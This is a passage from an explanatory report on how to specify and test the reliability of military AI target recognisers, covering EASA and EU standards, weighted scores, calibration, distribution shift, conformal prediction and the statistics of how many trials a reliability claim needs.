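| Operate in desert, mountains, cities, coasts and forests | Snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas | One fifth of images each |
| Operate in all four seasons | None shown | None shown |
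| Detect vehicles, infrastructure and weapon systems | None shown | 12 per cent for each of the seven combinations of these groups, and 16 per cent without a target |
| Withstand decoys | None shown | Decoys in 10 per cent of images in most sets and 40 per cent in the robustness set |
| Exceed a minimum mean average precision | None shown | None shown |

De Cacqueray and colleagues call these lists examples, so a real project might fill some of the gaps. The first row is a good refinement for an infrared camera because it adds the transition between day and night, and a vehicle and the ground can reach nearly the same temperature around dawn and dusk.

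The second row no longer includes desert. The snow in the component's list could come from the requirement to operate in all seasons, although the paper doesn't make that link. EASA's rules would allow the component's domain to leave out desert, but the developer would have to show how the narrower domain relates to the wider one. Someone would then have to withdraw the promise to work in desert or meet it by other means, such as a second sensor.

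The quotas also apply to each condition separately, so a data set can meet all of them and still lack important combinations. In a set of 3,000 images, 600 must show snow and 1,000 must show night scenes. All 600 snow images could show daytime, leaving the model with no examples of snow at night. In its final review, EASA asks for performance results that cover every pair of domain conditions, which would expose this gap. Covering every pair would still not guarantee an image of a decoy in snow at night, which combines three conditions.

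Broad target groups cause a similar problem. The system must recognise trucks, ships and tanks, but the data rules list only "vehicles", so a developer could fill the vehicle share entirely with trucks. Another rule assigns each image to exactly one data set, so that no image is used for both training and testing. But two video frames taken a fraction of a second apart can still go into different sets, and a model tested on near-copies of its training images will look better than it is.

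Finally, 84 per cent of the images must contain a target, whereas a drone on patrol may photograph mostly empty ground. Suppose a recogniser reports a target in 90 per cent of the images that contain one and in 2 per cent of those that don't. More than 99 per cent of its reports would be correct on a test set built to the Airbus quotas, but only about 31 per cent on a flight where one image in a hundred contains a target. Quotas are useful in training because they give the model enough examples of rare conditions. To predict performance in the field, testers must use realistic proportions or reweight the results to match them.

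### The missing score and the low assurance level

The Airbus example gives no minimum for mean average precision, and a buyer would find it hard to derive one from a hazard. It is easier to start with how many false reports the crew can tolerate. Suppose an operator can properly check six false reports an hour and the recogniser examines one image per second, or 3,600 an hour. The recogniser may then make at most one false report per 600 images.

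Mean average precision can't be used to set that limit, because it summarises performance over many confidence cut-offs, while the operator sees the results of only one. Two recognisers with the same mean average precision could produce very different numbers of false reports at the operator's cut-off. So the buyer needs a limit on false reports and a minimum detection rate for each important target, both at a stated cut-off. Mean average precision remains useful for comparing designs during development.

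The safety requirement is that the recogniser shall not cause safety repercussions, which is no easier to test. De Cacqueray and colleagues derived the recogniser's low assurance level, E, from its function and its concept of operations, in which a human operator makes the decisions.

The assurance level strongly affects the rest of the chain because EASA's objectives vary with it. EASA's table of objectives covers levels A to D but not E, so the method's strictest requirements don't apply to software that may help someone choose targets. The paper advises following the process anyway, but a supplier short of time could choose not to. If a later version passed its labels directly to a weapon, the concept of operations would change and the assessment would have to start again.

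### Can European standards do the same for every sector?

The EU AI Act leaves most of the precise detail to technical standards. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement in these texts, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An annex links a standard's requirements to the provisions of the Act.

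A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The work ran late, and in October 2025 the two bodies announced an exceptional fast track. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee handles the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus.

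The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work, so a supplier could follow it without its model reaching any particular score. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from the same month, listed the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data sets as still under development. It also listed as unfinished the standard on evaluating computer vision, which is the closest to covering civilian systems that resemble a target recogniser.

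In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues try to turn the Act into a list of checks. Each check is either a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures behaviour. Five of the seven robustness checks are tests, but all seven human oversight checks are controls. One of these controls confirms that an operator can take over at any time, but not that a tired operator would notice the need to. EASA goes further and requests tests of whether users can actually oversee the system. Some of the robustness tests are also weaker than they sound, because they have no pass mark and check whether the developer has carried out adversarial testing.

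Test results also have to be repeatable between laboratories, which is hard when the same model can give different outputs between runs. Bisconti and Galisai propose requiring stable measurements instead of identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the software versions and random settings for a first measurement, then vary them in a controlled way and report how much the score changes.

### Who decides what error rate is acceptable?

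CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company that sells the system therefore decides how much risk is acceptable, within any limits the law sets.

Bisconti and Galisai give the best reason for leaving numbers out of a general standard. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be too high for medical diagnosis, so no single figure can suit both. They propose that general standards define the methods of measurement and that a separate profile for each sector set the thresholds. A clinical profile could set a minimum share of sick patients detected and of healthy patients cleared, and a railway profile could use the same tests with different limits.

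Sector profiles would make the numbers more sensible, but somebody still has to choose those numbers. Suppose that at one cut-off a recogniser misses 5 of 100 launchers and labels 20 of 1,000 lorries as launchers. At a stricter cut-off, it misses 15 launchers and mislabels 4 lorries. Tests can measure these errors precisely, but they can't determine how to weigh the danger to soldiers from a missed launcher against the danger to lorry drivers from a false label.

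There is a reasonable case for letting standards committees set the limits. Their members know what is technically achievable, and a common limit stops suppliers from competing by adopting looser ones. Engineers have long relied on standards to set limits for dangerous products, and few people want a parliament to vote on each limit.

The case against letting the committee choose the figure is that technical experts have no mandate from the people who bear the risk, yet a presumption of conformity gives their figure nearly the force of law. An organisation that had questioned the Commission about transparency and the diversity of experts in JTC 21 complained to the European Ombudsman. The committee's work also goes well beyond engineering, since the draft on risk management has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

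The critics are right that expertise in measurement doesn't confer authority over other people's safety. This is a reason to divide the work, but standards are still useful. A committee can decide how to measure and report error rates, while a regulator, or a ministry for military systems, chooses the acceptable level and publishes its reasons where secrecy allows. The draft sets no risk levels, which is defensible only if someone with that kind of authority sets them. For products that no sector profile covers, the seller will often choose the level.

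### When requirements conflict

Even when requirements are well written, improving a design on one can worsen it on another. Suppose developers add many decoys to the training data. The model then labels 8 per cent of decoys as launchers instead of 30 per cent, but the share of real launchers it finds falls from 92 to 86 per cent. The thresholds in the first table make the decision easy. They allow at most 10 per cent of decoys to be labelled as launchers and require the model to find at least 85 per cent of real launchers. The new model meets both, while the old one fails on decoys even though it finds more real launchers. EASA's guidance similarly lets developers choose a simpler model with a higher error as long as it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models may generalise better and are easier to explain.

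If no model meets both thresholds, the developer can add a sensor, or the buyer can approve the system for fewer conditions. The buyer can also relax a threshold, but that decision belongs to whoever accepted the hazard behind it, and it should be recorded with its reasons. If a developer quietly lowers the pass mark after seeing the results, the test no longer traces back to the original principle. Development also produces unforeseen requirements, such as a minimum image contrast, and EASA wants these sent back to the safety assessment so that a local fix doesn't create a hazard elsewhere.

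Explanation and secrecy conflict in two ways. A customer may keep the operating conditions secret, which leaves the developer to guess at them. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest involving the customer in training the model and using synthetic images to fill gaps in the data. An explanation can also help an enemy who obtains it. If it reveals that the model recognises launchers by their hot engines, the enemy can put heaters in dummy launchers.

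Much of this second conflict disappears once the requirement names who should receive the explanation. EASA asks applicants to list the people other than users who need explanations and to describe what each group needs. For a recogniser, the operator might see which part of the image led to the label, and an investigator with security clearance might get the full records. This doesn't help the lorry driver's family, who may never see the evidence. Independent examiners with clearance could review it for them, but the family would have to trust the examiners' conclusions.

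A third conflict is between keeping up with the enemy and keeping the evidence valid. New decoys call for frequent updates, and each update may need to be certified again. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect military updates to be more frequent than civil ones, and think ED-324 may need adjusting as a result.

### Why a single score can hide a failure

Buyers who face many requirements may be tempted to combine them into one weighted score. The next table does this for two imaginary recognisers.

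| | Weight | Minimum | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real launchers found | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Decoys rejected | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Explanations that operators rate as useful | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Weighted score | | | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Recogniser A ranks first although it classifies 60 per cent of decoys as real launchers. A weighted sum allows this because a high score on one requirement can offset a low score on another. Here a gain of no more than 0.6 of a percentage point on detection makes up for a loss of one point on decoys, and good explanations can also make up for it. No commander would accept that trade if it were stated openly. The ranking is also fragile, since moving 0.05 of the weight from detection to decoys puts recogniser B ahead.

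Mean average precision hides failures in the same way. The Airbus recogniser has eight target types. If it scored 0.90 on seven of them and 0.30 on missile launchers, its mean would be 0.825, enough to pass a minimum of 0.80, even though missile launchers might be the most important type to recognise.

The remedy is to set a separate minimum for each requirement that guards against a serious hazard, and to reject any system that misses one. A weighted score can then rank the remaining systems, since all of them are acceptable. But covering eight target types in five environments at three times of day would take 120 minimums, each needing its own test images and each giving a good system another chance to fail by bad luck. Buyers therefore have to identify the hazards first, then choose the few combinations where a failure would do the most harm.

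## How is reliability measured?

The European Defence Agency's annex lists five tests of reliability. They cover performance on data like the training data, performance on slightly different data, recognition of very different data, the quality of the model's confidence estimates, and resistance to inputs that an adversary has altered. The annex gives no formulas or pass marks. The agency took the list from the article *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts whether better scores on such tests make a model reliable.

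Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) describe the procedures in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, the study that the article summarises. They ran all five tests on more than 500 image classifiers, each with one of three tasks: naming animals in camera-trap photographs, naming land uses in satellite images, or finding cancer in tissue samples.

### Familiar data

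For the first test, developers run the finished model on the test set and divide the number of correct answers by the number of images. A high score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training images, but only if the test images are entirely new. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a detector of landmines in drone images was 99.3 per cent accurate on a partially withheld test set and 71.5 per cent accurate on a completely withheld one.

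Average accuracy can hide a weak subgroup, just as mean average precision can hide a weak target class, so testers can report the worst subgroup beside it:

worst-subgroup accuracy = the minimum, over all subgroups g, of (correct answers in g ÷ images in g).

Suppose a recogniser is tested on 900 daytime images and 100 night images, and gets 95 per cent of the daytime images and 60 per cent of the night images right. Its average accuracy is 91.5 per cent, but its worst-subgroup accuracy is 60 per cent, which is the figure that matters for a night flight. Someone has to identify the subgroups first, though, and scores for small subgroups are uncertain.

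Even a good subgroup score is a poor guide to reliability in a single case. Two models with the same accuracy can make their errors on different images, and which one a developer gets may depend on the random settings used in training. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose training several comparably accurate models and measuring how much the models disagree about each person. They read the EU AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for the whole data set. The same check would work for military images, which the Act doesn't cover. If five equally good recognisers disagree about a lorry, the operator has reason to doubt the label on the screen.

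### Slightly changed data

The second test repeats the first on images from other places, cameras or seasons. Corso and colleagues calculate

s = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ / p₀),

where p₀ is the model's performance on familiar data, pᵢ its performance on the i-th changed data set, and N the number of changed sets. A score of 1 means no loss. They used two real changes for each task, such as tissue samples from other hospitals, and one set of artificially degraded images.

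Because the score is a ratio, a consistent model scores well even if it performs poorly. A model that is right half the time in all conditions scores 1, while one whose accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent scores 0.84. Buyers therefore also need the raw accuracy figures.

Lekhak and colleagues tested how natural shift affects landmine detectors. They trained 35 versions of nine types of detector to find two kinds of surface landmine, using images taken in Italy of realistic replicas. They then tested the detectors on other Italian images and on images from the United States, where the backgrounds, slopes, camera angles and distances were different. All 35 did worse on the American images. The table shows the highest-scoring detector on each set of test images.

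| Detector | Measure | Italy | United States | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | Mean average precision, looser version | 0.908 | 0.470 | 52% |
| | Mean average precision, strict version | 0.687 | 0.338 | 49% |
| | Recall | 0.847 | 0.397 | 47% |
| RF-DETR-Large | Mean average precision, looser version | 0.880 | 0.799 | 91% |
| | Mean average precision, strict version | 0.631 | 0.623 | 99% |
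| | Recall | 0.805 | 0.675 | 84% |

A buyer who chose by the scores on the Italian images would have picked a detector that misses 60 per cent of the mines in the American images. The choice of metric matters almost as much as the choice of test images. RF-DETR-Large's score on the strict version of mean average precision hardly fell between the Italian and American images, but the share of mines it missed rose from about a fifth to about a third. Recall, the share of mines detected, is the important figure for someone walking across the field.

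The experiment covers only one pair of countries, and so many things changed at once that nobody can tell which of them made the results worse. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) changed only the background. They cut objects out of ordinary photographs, pasted them onto other natural scenes, and ran five detectors on the results. The number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 per cent. For the worst-affected detector, misses more than tripled, but a summary of its average precision fell by only 11 per cent. False alarms also fell in all five detectors, which probably helps explain why average precision fell so little. Pasted images can look unnatural, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found a similar effect of background in unaltered photographs.

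The two experiments rank similar detectors in almost opposite orders. RF-DETR-Large was the most robust design in the landmine test but lost the most average precision when the backgrounds changed. YOLO26-Medium lost the least with new backgrounds but kept only 42 per cent of its score between Italy and the United States. The training data differed, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it fits Corso and colleagues' finding that robustness to one kind of change only weakly predicted robustness to another across their own data sets. A requirement for "robustness" should therefore name the changes the system will face.

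### Inputs unlike the training data

For the third test, the system computes a strangeness score for each image and flags those above a threshold. A common score is simply how unsure the model is of its best label. Testers mix familiar and unfamiliar images and calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC:

AUROC = P(an unfamiliar image gets a higher strangeness score than a familiar one).

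Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Corso and colleagues average the AUROC of four scoring methods.

AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, but a system in use has only one. Testers can instead set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues ran this test on 14 image classifiers. When they used common scores based on the model's confidence, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images passed on average.

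Li and colleagues argue that better engineering won't fix this, because the scores don't measure whether an image shows an unfamiliar kind of object. Low confidence means that the model does not clearly favour one of the labels it was trained on. Confidence can be low for an ordinary image that shows two objects, and high for a kind of object that was absent from the training data. Other methods measure how far an image lies from the training images in the model's internal representation, but that representation contains mainly features useful for the model's original task. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. One distance-based method reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. A recogniser trained on tanks and lorries might likewise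 classify a combine harvester as a tank with high confidence.

Testers can unintentionally make this test too easy. Corso and colleagues tested whether each model could reject random noise and images from the other tasks, so the animal classifier had to reject tissue samples. They acknowledge that such inputs may not be the ones a user would want flagged. A classifier that scores well against tissue samples may still fail to flag a new model of truck.

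### Calibration

To test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) · |accᵢ − confᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the number of predictions in bin i, N the total, accᵢ the share that are correct, and confᵢ their average confidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels.

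| Bin | Labels | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 0.054 |

In the lowest bin, the model's confidence is 60 per cent but its accuracy is only 30 per cent, a much larger gap than the overall error of 5.4 percentage points. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore suggests that cautious users also look at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 30 percentage points.

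The result also depends on how the engineer chooses the bins, as *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) warns. Errors within a bin can cancel out, for example when a model is too confident at night and too hesitant by day. Even a model that cannot tell one vehicle from another can get a perfect score. If nine vehicles in ten are lorries and the model labels every vehicle "lorry, 90 per cent", its calibration error is zero. Similarly, researchers at Princeton University report that the calibration of recent AI agents has improved noticeably, but their ability to tell which tasks they will fail has not improved as much.

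The Brier score avoids both problems. For a yes-or-no question it is

B = (1/N) · Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²,

where pⱼ is the stated probability for case j, and yⱼ is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 otherwise. It needs no bins. The lorry model scores 0.09, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

A model that is well calibrated on familiar images may become poorly calibrated when the weather changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders (networks that turn images into lists of numbers), each with a simple classifier added, on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud. On two data sets of ordinary colour images, heavy cloud raised the average calibration error from 0.023 to 0.44 for encoders trained on images of this kind, and from 0.024 to 0.25 for encoders trained on everyday photographs. Temperature scaling,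 a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on familiar data, couldn't make up for the increase. Another method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it in clear conditions.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers and tested them on data with real changes in hospital equipment, population and location. Classifiers built on large pre-trained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several models improved calibration further. However, improving calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data.

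Calibration is worth reporting only alongside accuracy, because it can improve when a model's accuracy falls. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that some newer image models are underconfident, and that their calibration error falls as images get worse. Suppose a model's confidence is 80 per cent and it is right 90 per cent of the time. If fog cuts its accuracy to 80 per cent and its confidence stays the same, its calibration becomes perfect.

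### Inputs altered by an adversary

In the fifth test, engineers attack the model themselves. Corso and colleagues used four standard attack programs that search for small changes to an image that will produce a wrong label. Each pixel could change by at most 3 steps on a brightness scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice. The score is

s = p_attack / p₀,

the accuracy under attack divided by the ordinary accuracy. Only adversarial training, in which developers attack the images during training, raised this score consistently, and it cost some accuracy on the animal photographs.

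A good score means that these four attacks failed. A cleverer one might succeed, so the test gives an upper limit on the model's true resistance. Certified robustness gives a lower limit, by proving for a particular image x that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ of size at most R,

where f(x) is the model's label for x.

One way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the label that the model gives most often. If σ is the strength of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, then no change smaller than

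R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Since developers estimate p from a sample, they use a cautious lower value and accept a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

With brightness running from 0 to 1, σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, R is about 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image of 100 by 100 pixels, moves each pixel by less than one step in 255, so the guarantee covers only very small changes. An enemy who throws a camouflage net over a tank changes thousands of pixels by far more than that, so the certificate doesn't apply. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, so a model can be certified as robust even when it labels a farm lorry as a missile launcher. Testers therefore count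 only the images that are both certified and correctly labelled. The added noise also tends to lower accuracy.

### Abstaining, prediction sets and monitors

These measurements also have a use while a system is running, because a recogniser that knows when it is likely to be wrong can pass the decision to someone else. The simplest way is to abstain below the confidence cut-off, here called λ. With enough labelled examples, engineers can choose λ so that

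P(label correct | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate among the labels shown. They should also report how many images the system still answers, since one that answers almost nothing can easily be accurate.

Abstention works only if a classifier's mistakes have low confidence scores. In the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, the classifiers still answered nearly every image under the heaviest simulated cloud, with an average accuracy of 0.15, so an operator relying on abstention would have received mostly wrong answers with high confidence scores.

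Conformal prediction shows a set of possible labels instead of one. In its basic form, engineers take labelled examples that the model has not trained on, say 999 of them. For each, they compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, and they sort the results. For a 90 per cent guarantee they take the 900th smallest. If it is 0.85, the system will list every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. An image scored as launcher 0.55, lorry 0.30, tank 0.10 and other 0.05 then produces the set "launcher or lorry". The method guarantees that

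P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

here with α at 0.10, however bad the model is. A bad model just produces longer sets.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, explain that the 90 per cent guarantee can mean little when there are only two labels. A system meets it by giving only the correct label for 80 per cent of images, only the wrong label for 10 per cent, and both labels for the rest. A system that gives both labels for 90 per cent of images and only the wrong label for the other 10 per cent also meets it, even though none of its outputs are useful.

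The guarantee is also an average. On a collection of skin images, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the sets contained the right answer at the guaranteed rate overall, but more often than that for harmless moles and less often for melanoma.

Above all, the guarantee assumes exchangeability. The examples used for calibration and those met later must be so alike that shuffling them together would make no difference. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage fell below the promised level when tissue images came from other hospitals, or when the proportion of images with tumours changed. This second kind of shift is easy to overlook. A recogniser calibrated where one vehicle in ten is a launcher can lose its guarantee where one in a thousand is, even if the images are just as clear. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, on tables of data from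 the Covid-19 pandemic, coverage clustered near the 90 per cent target before the shift and ranged from 12 to 100 per cent after it.

Mehrtens and colleagues restored the coverage guarantee by recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals. An army in a new theatre would first have to find out what its 1,000 images showed, which may mean sending someone to the site. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses instead of new labels, which recovers part of the lost coverage but makes the prediction sets larger.

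Input monitors check the image instead of the label. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes one that flags images that look degraded compared with clean reference images. It is scored by AUROC and is not intended to predict individual mistakes. Such a monitor can warn the crew about a dirty lens, but a sharp image of an unknown vehicle may pass unflagged. It relies on harmful changes being visible in the features it compares.

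### Do the metrics measure reliability?

A metric has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. *AutoMetrics* (2025) lists two related checks: whether a metric represents what it is supposed to measure, and whether it agrees with a trusted reference.

The five tests do only moderately well on the first check. The European Defence Agency and NIST both define reliability for a system in operation, but all five tests use fixed collections of images, so they don't cover failures such as a camera overheating in flight or software crashing. Other lists are too broad. *Measuring Reliability*, a guidance card for British defence projects, includes privacy and clear explanations under reliability testing. Both are worthwhile, but they aren't part of reliability, since a recogniser could fail on both and still find every tank.

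The obvious reference for the second check is how often a system fails in service, but Corso and colleagues had no such data. CSET's objection starts from this lack of data. Engineers improve what they can measure in the hope that real-world performance will improve too. But according to CSET, almost every change to the training of the 500 models improved only one metric. If the metrics don't improve together, there is little reason to expect unmeasured properties to improve.

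The correlations in the study support this. For most pairs of metrics, R² was below 0.2, meaning that differences in one accounted for less than a fifth of the differences in the other. But the article's claim is stronger than the study's. Corso and colleagues removed the average differences between training approaches before calculating the correlations, so the figures describe models trained in broadly similar ways. Combining several models improved every metric except recognition of unfamiliar inputs, and the best models trained on artificially varied images improved on nearly every metric. CSET itself names pre-training as an exception.

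Part of the objection still matters to a buyer, because a good result on one test can't stand in for a result on another. Even passing all five would not guarantee reliability in the field. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) adds that accuracy, calibration and robustness scores all describe a single trained model, so they don't show whether a retrained version would respond to the same things.

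A metric can expose unreliability without capturing every aspect of reliability. A detector that finds 40 per cent of the mines at an American test site is unfit for that site under any reasonable definition, and its Italian scores would not have revealed the problem. CSET accepts this point and concludes that many useful tools already exist.

Failures also need checking, because the test itself may be wrong. In the original landmine data set, the codes for the two mine types were swapped in the American images. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the codes and rescored the same predictions, the average score of five detectors rose from 10 to 35 per cent. The detectors still performed poorly, but the swapped codes had caused most of their apparent collapse.

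So failing a sound test proves more than passing one, and buyers can give failures more weight. The British card sets a sensible minimum, that an AI system must be at least as reliable as the people or equipment it replaces. Checking this means testing both on the same task, which also makes the metric more relevant to the job. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, suggest grading how well a system's performance is known separately from how good it is. A mediocre recogniser with thorough tests can then get the top grade for performance characterisation, while an apparently excellent one with a single benchmark score from a similar task gets the second lowest.

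## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

A recogniser that finds all 100 targets in a test may still miss 3 per cent of targets in use, because a system with that miss rate would find all 100 in about one test in 21. A claim of a lower failure rate needs more trials to support it.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, the tester makes n large enough that a system exactly at p would pass with probability of at most 1 − C:

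(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, n is 2,995. At this confidence, 3/p is a good approximation.

If the tester allows one failure, the chance of seeing either none or one must stay below the same limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C.

That raises the number of trials from 2,995 to 4,742.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
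|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

The tester has to choose the column before starting. Planning for 2,995 trials, seeing one failure and then continuing to 4,742 gives the system a second chance to pass, so a system exactly at the limit would pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

Repairing the fault doesn't make the original test sufficient either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that gaining confidence that it hasn't requires running the repaired program for a long time without failure. For a neural network, a repair usually means retraining, which can change the model's answer to any image.

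Many good systems also fail tests that allow no failures. A system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the 2,995-trial test, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. Allowing a few failures would let more good systems pass, but the test would require more trials.

### A separate claim for each condition

De Cacqueray and colleagues describe a target recogniser that has to work at three times of day in five environments, which makes 15 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent in each combination takes 299 failure-free trials, or 4,485 in total. Each trial needs a real target, because a miss can only happen when a target is present.

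Spreading 299 trials over all 15 cells would give each cell only about 20. If the recogniser found every target, the results would support an average miss rate below 1 per cent for an even mix of conditions, but within each cell they would rule out only miss rates above about 14 per cent.

With eight target types, the number of cells rises to 120 and the number of trials to 35,880. This is an upper limit, because some combinations don't occur. If ships appear only at sea and the other seven types only on land, 87 cells remain and the total falls to 26,013.

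A recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent in every cell, ten times better than required, would pass all 15 failure-free tests only about once in 90 attempts. With 120 cells it would practically never pass. A buyer who wants a separate minimum for each cell must therefore set fewer of them, or allow some misses per cell and pay for more trials. The confidence level in each cell can stay at 95 per cent, because a recogniser that misses too often in even one cell has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test.

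### Why 3,000 images can count as 275

These formulas assume independent trials. A drone that photographs the same tank 100 times on one flight doesn't provide 100 independent trials, because the weather, the light and the tank's camouflage hardly change between images. Survey statisticians use a correction for this kind of grouping:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where N is the number of images, m the number per flight, and ρ the correlation between results from the same flight. With 3,000 images from 30 flights of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 3,000 / 10.9, or about 275. That is too few for even one of the 15 cells.

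Taking more pictures on the same flights barely helps. No matter how many images the 30 flights produce, the effective sample size can't exceed 30 / 0.1, or 300. Spreading the 3,000 images over 300 flights, with ten images each, raises the effective sample size to about 1,579. The money should therefore go towards more flights and different vehicles and sites. Synthetic images have the same weakness if they all come from one 3D model of a tank.

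The correction is only a rough guide for failure-free tests, since it describes the uncertainty of an average. The tester also needs an estimate of ρ, and a test with no failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. The tester can estimate ρ from the results of an earlier version of the recogniser that had more misses.

### Matching the mix of conditions in use

An operational profile lists the conditions that a system will meet and how often it will meet each one. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of use and the system fails there at a rate pᵢ, its failure rate in use is

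p = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ.

Suppose a recogniser misses 10 per cent of targets in snow and 1 per cent in each of four other environments. It would miss 2.8 per cent on a test set with equal shares of all five, as in the Airbus data rules, but 8.2 per cent in a winter deployment where 80 per cent of targets are in snow. More generally, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

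Reweighting the results works only if testers know the new mix of conditions and have tested every condition in it. It also makes the estimate less precise. If 600 of 3,000 test images show snow and the tester reweights them to represent 80 per cent of use, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 920 images, because it depends mainly on those 600.

In war, the mix can also depend on the recogniser itself. An enemy who learns that it fails in snow will move launchers when it snows. Setting a separate minimum for each cell protects against this, because the overall miss rate can't be higher than the worst cell's. It doesn't protect against a new decoy or camouflage net that belongs to no cell.

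### Failures too rare to test for

A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that just meets it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

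In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test such a claim. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

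They also examined a shortcut called a reliability growth model, which projects future reliability from the improvement seen as developers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs are hard to find because they rarely cause failures.

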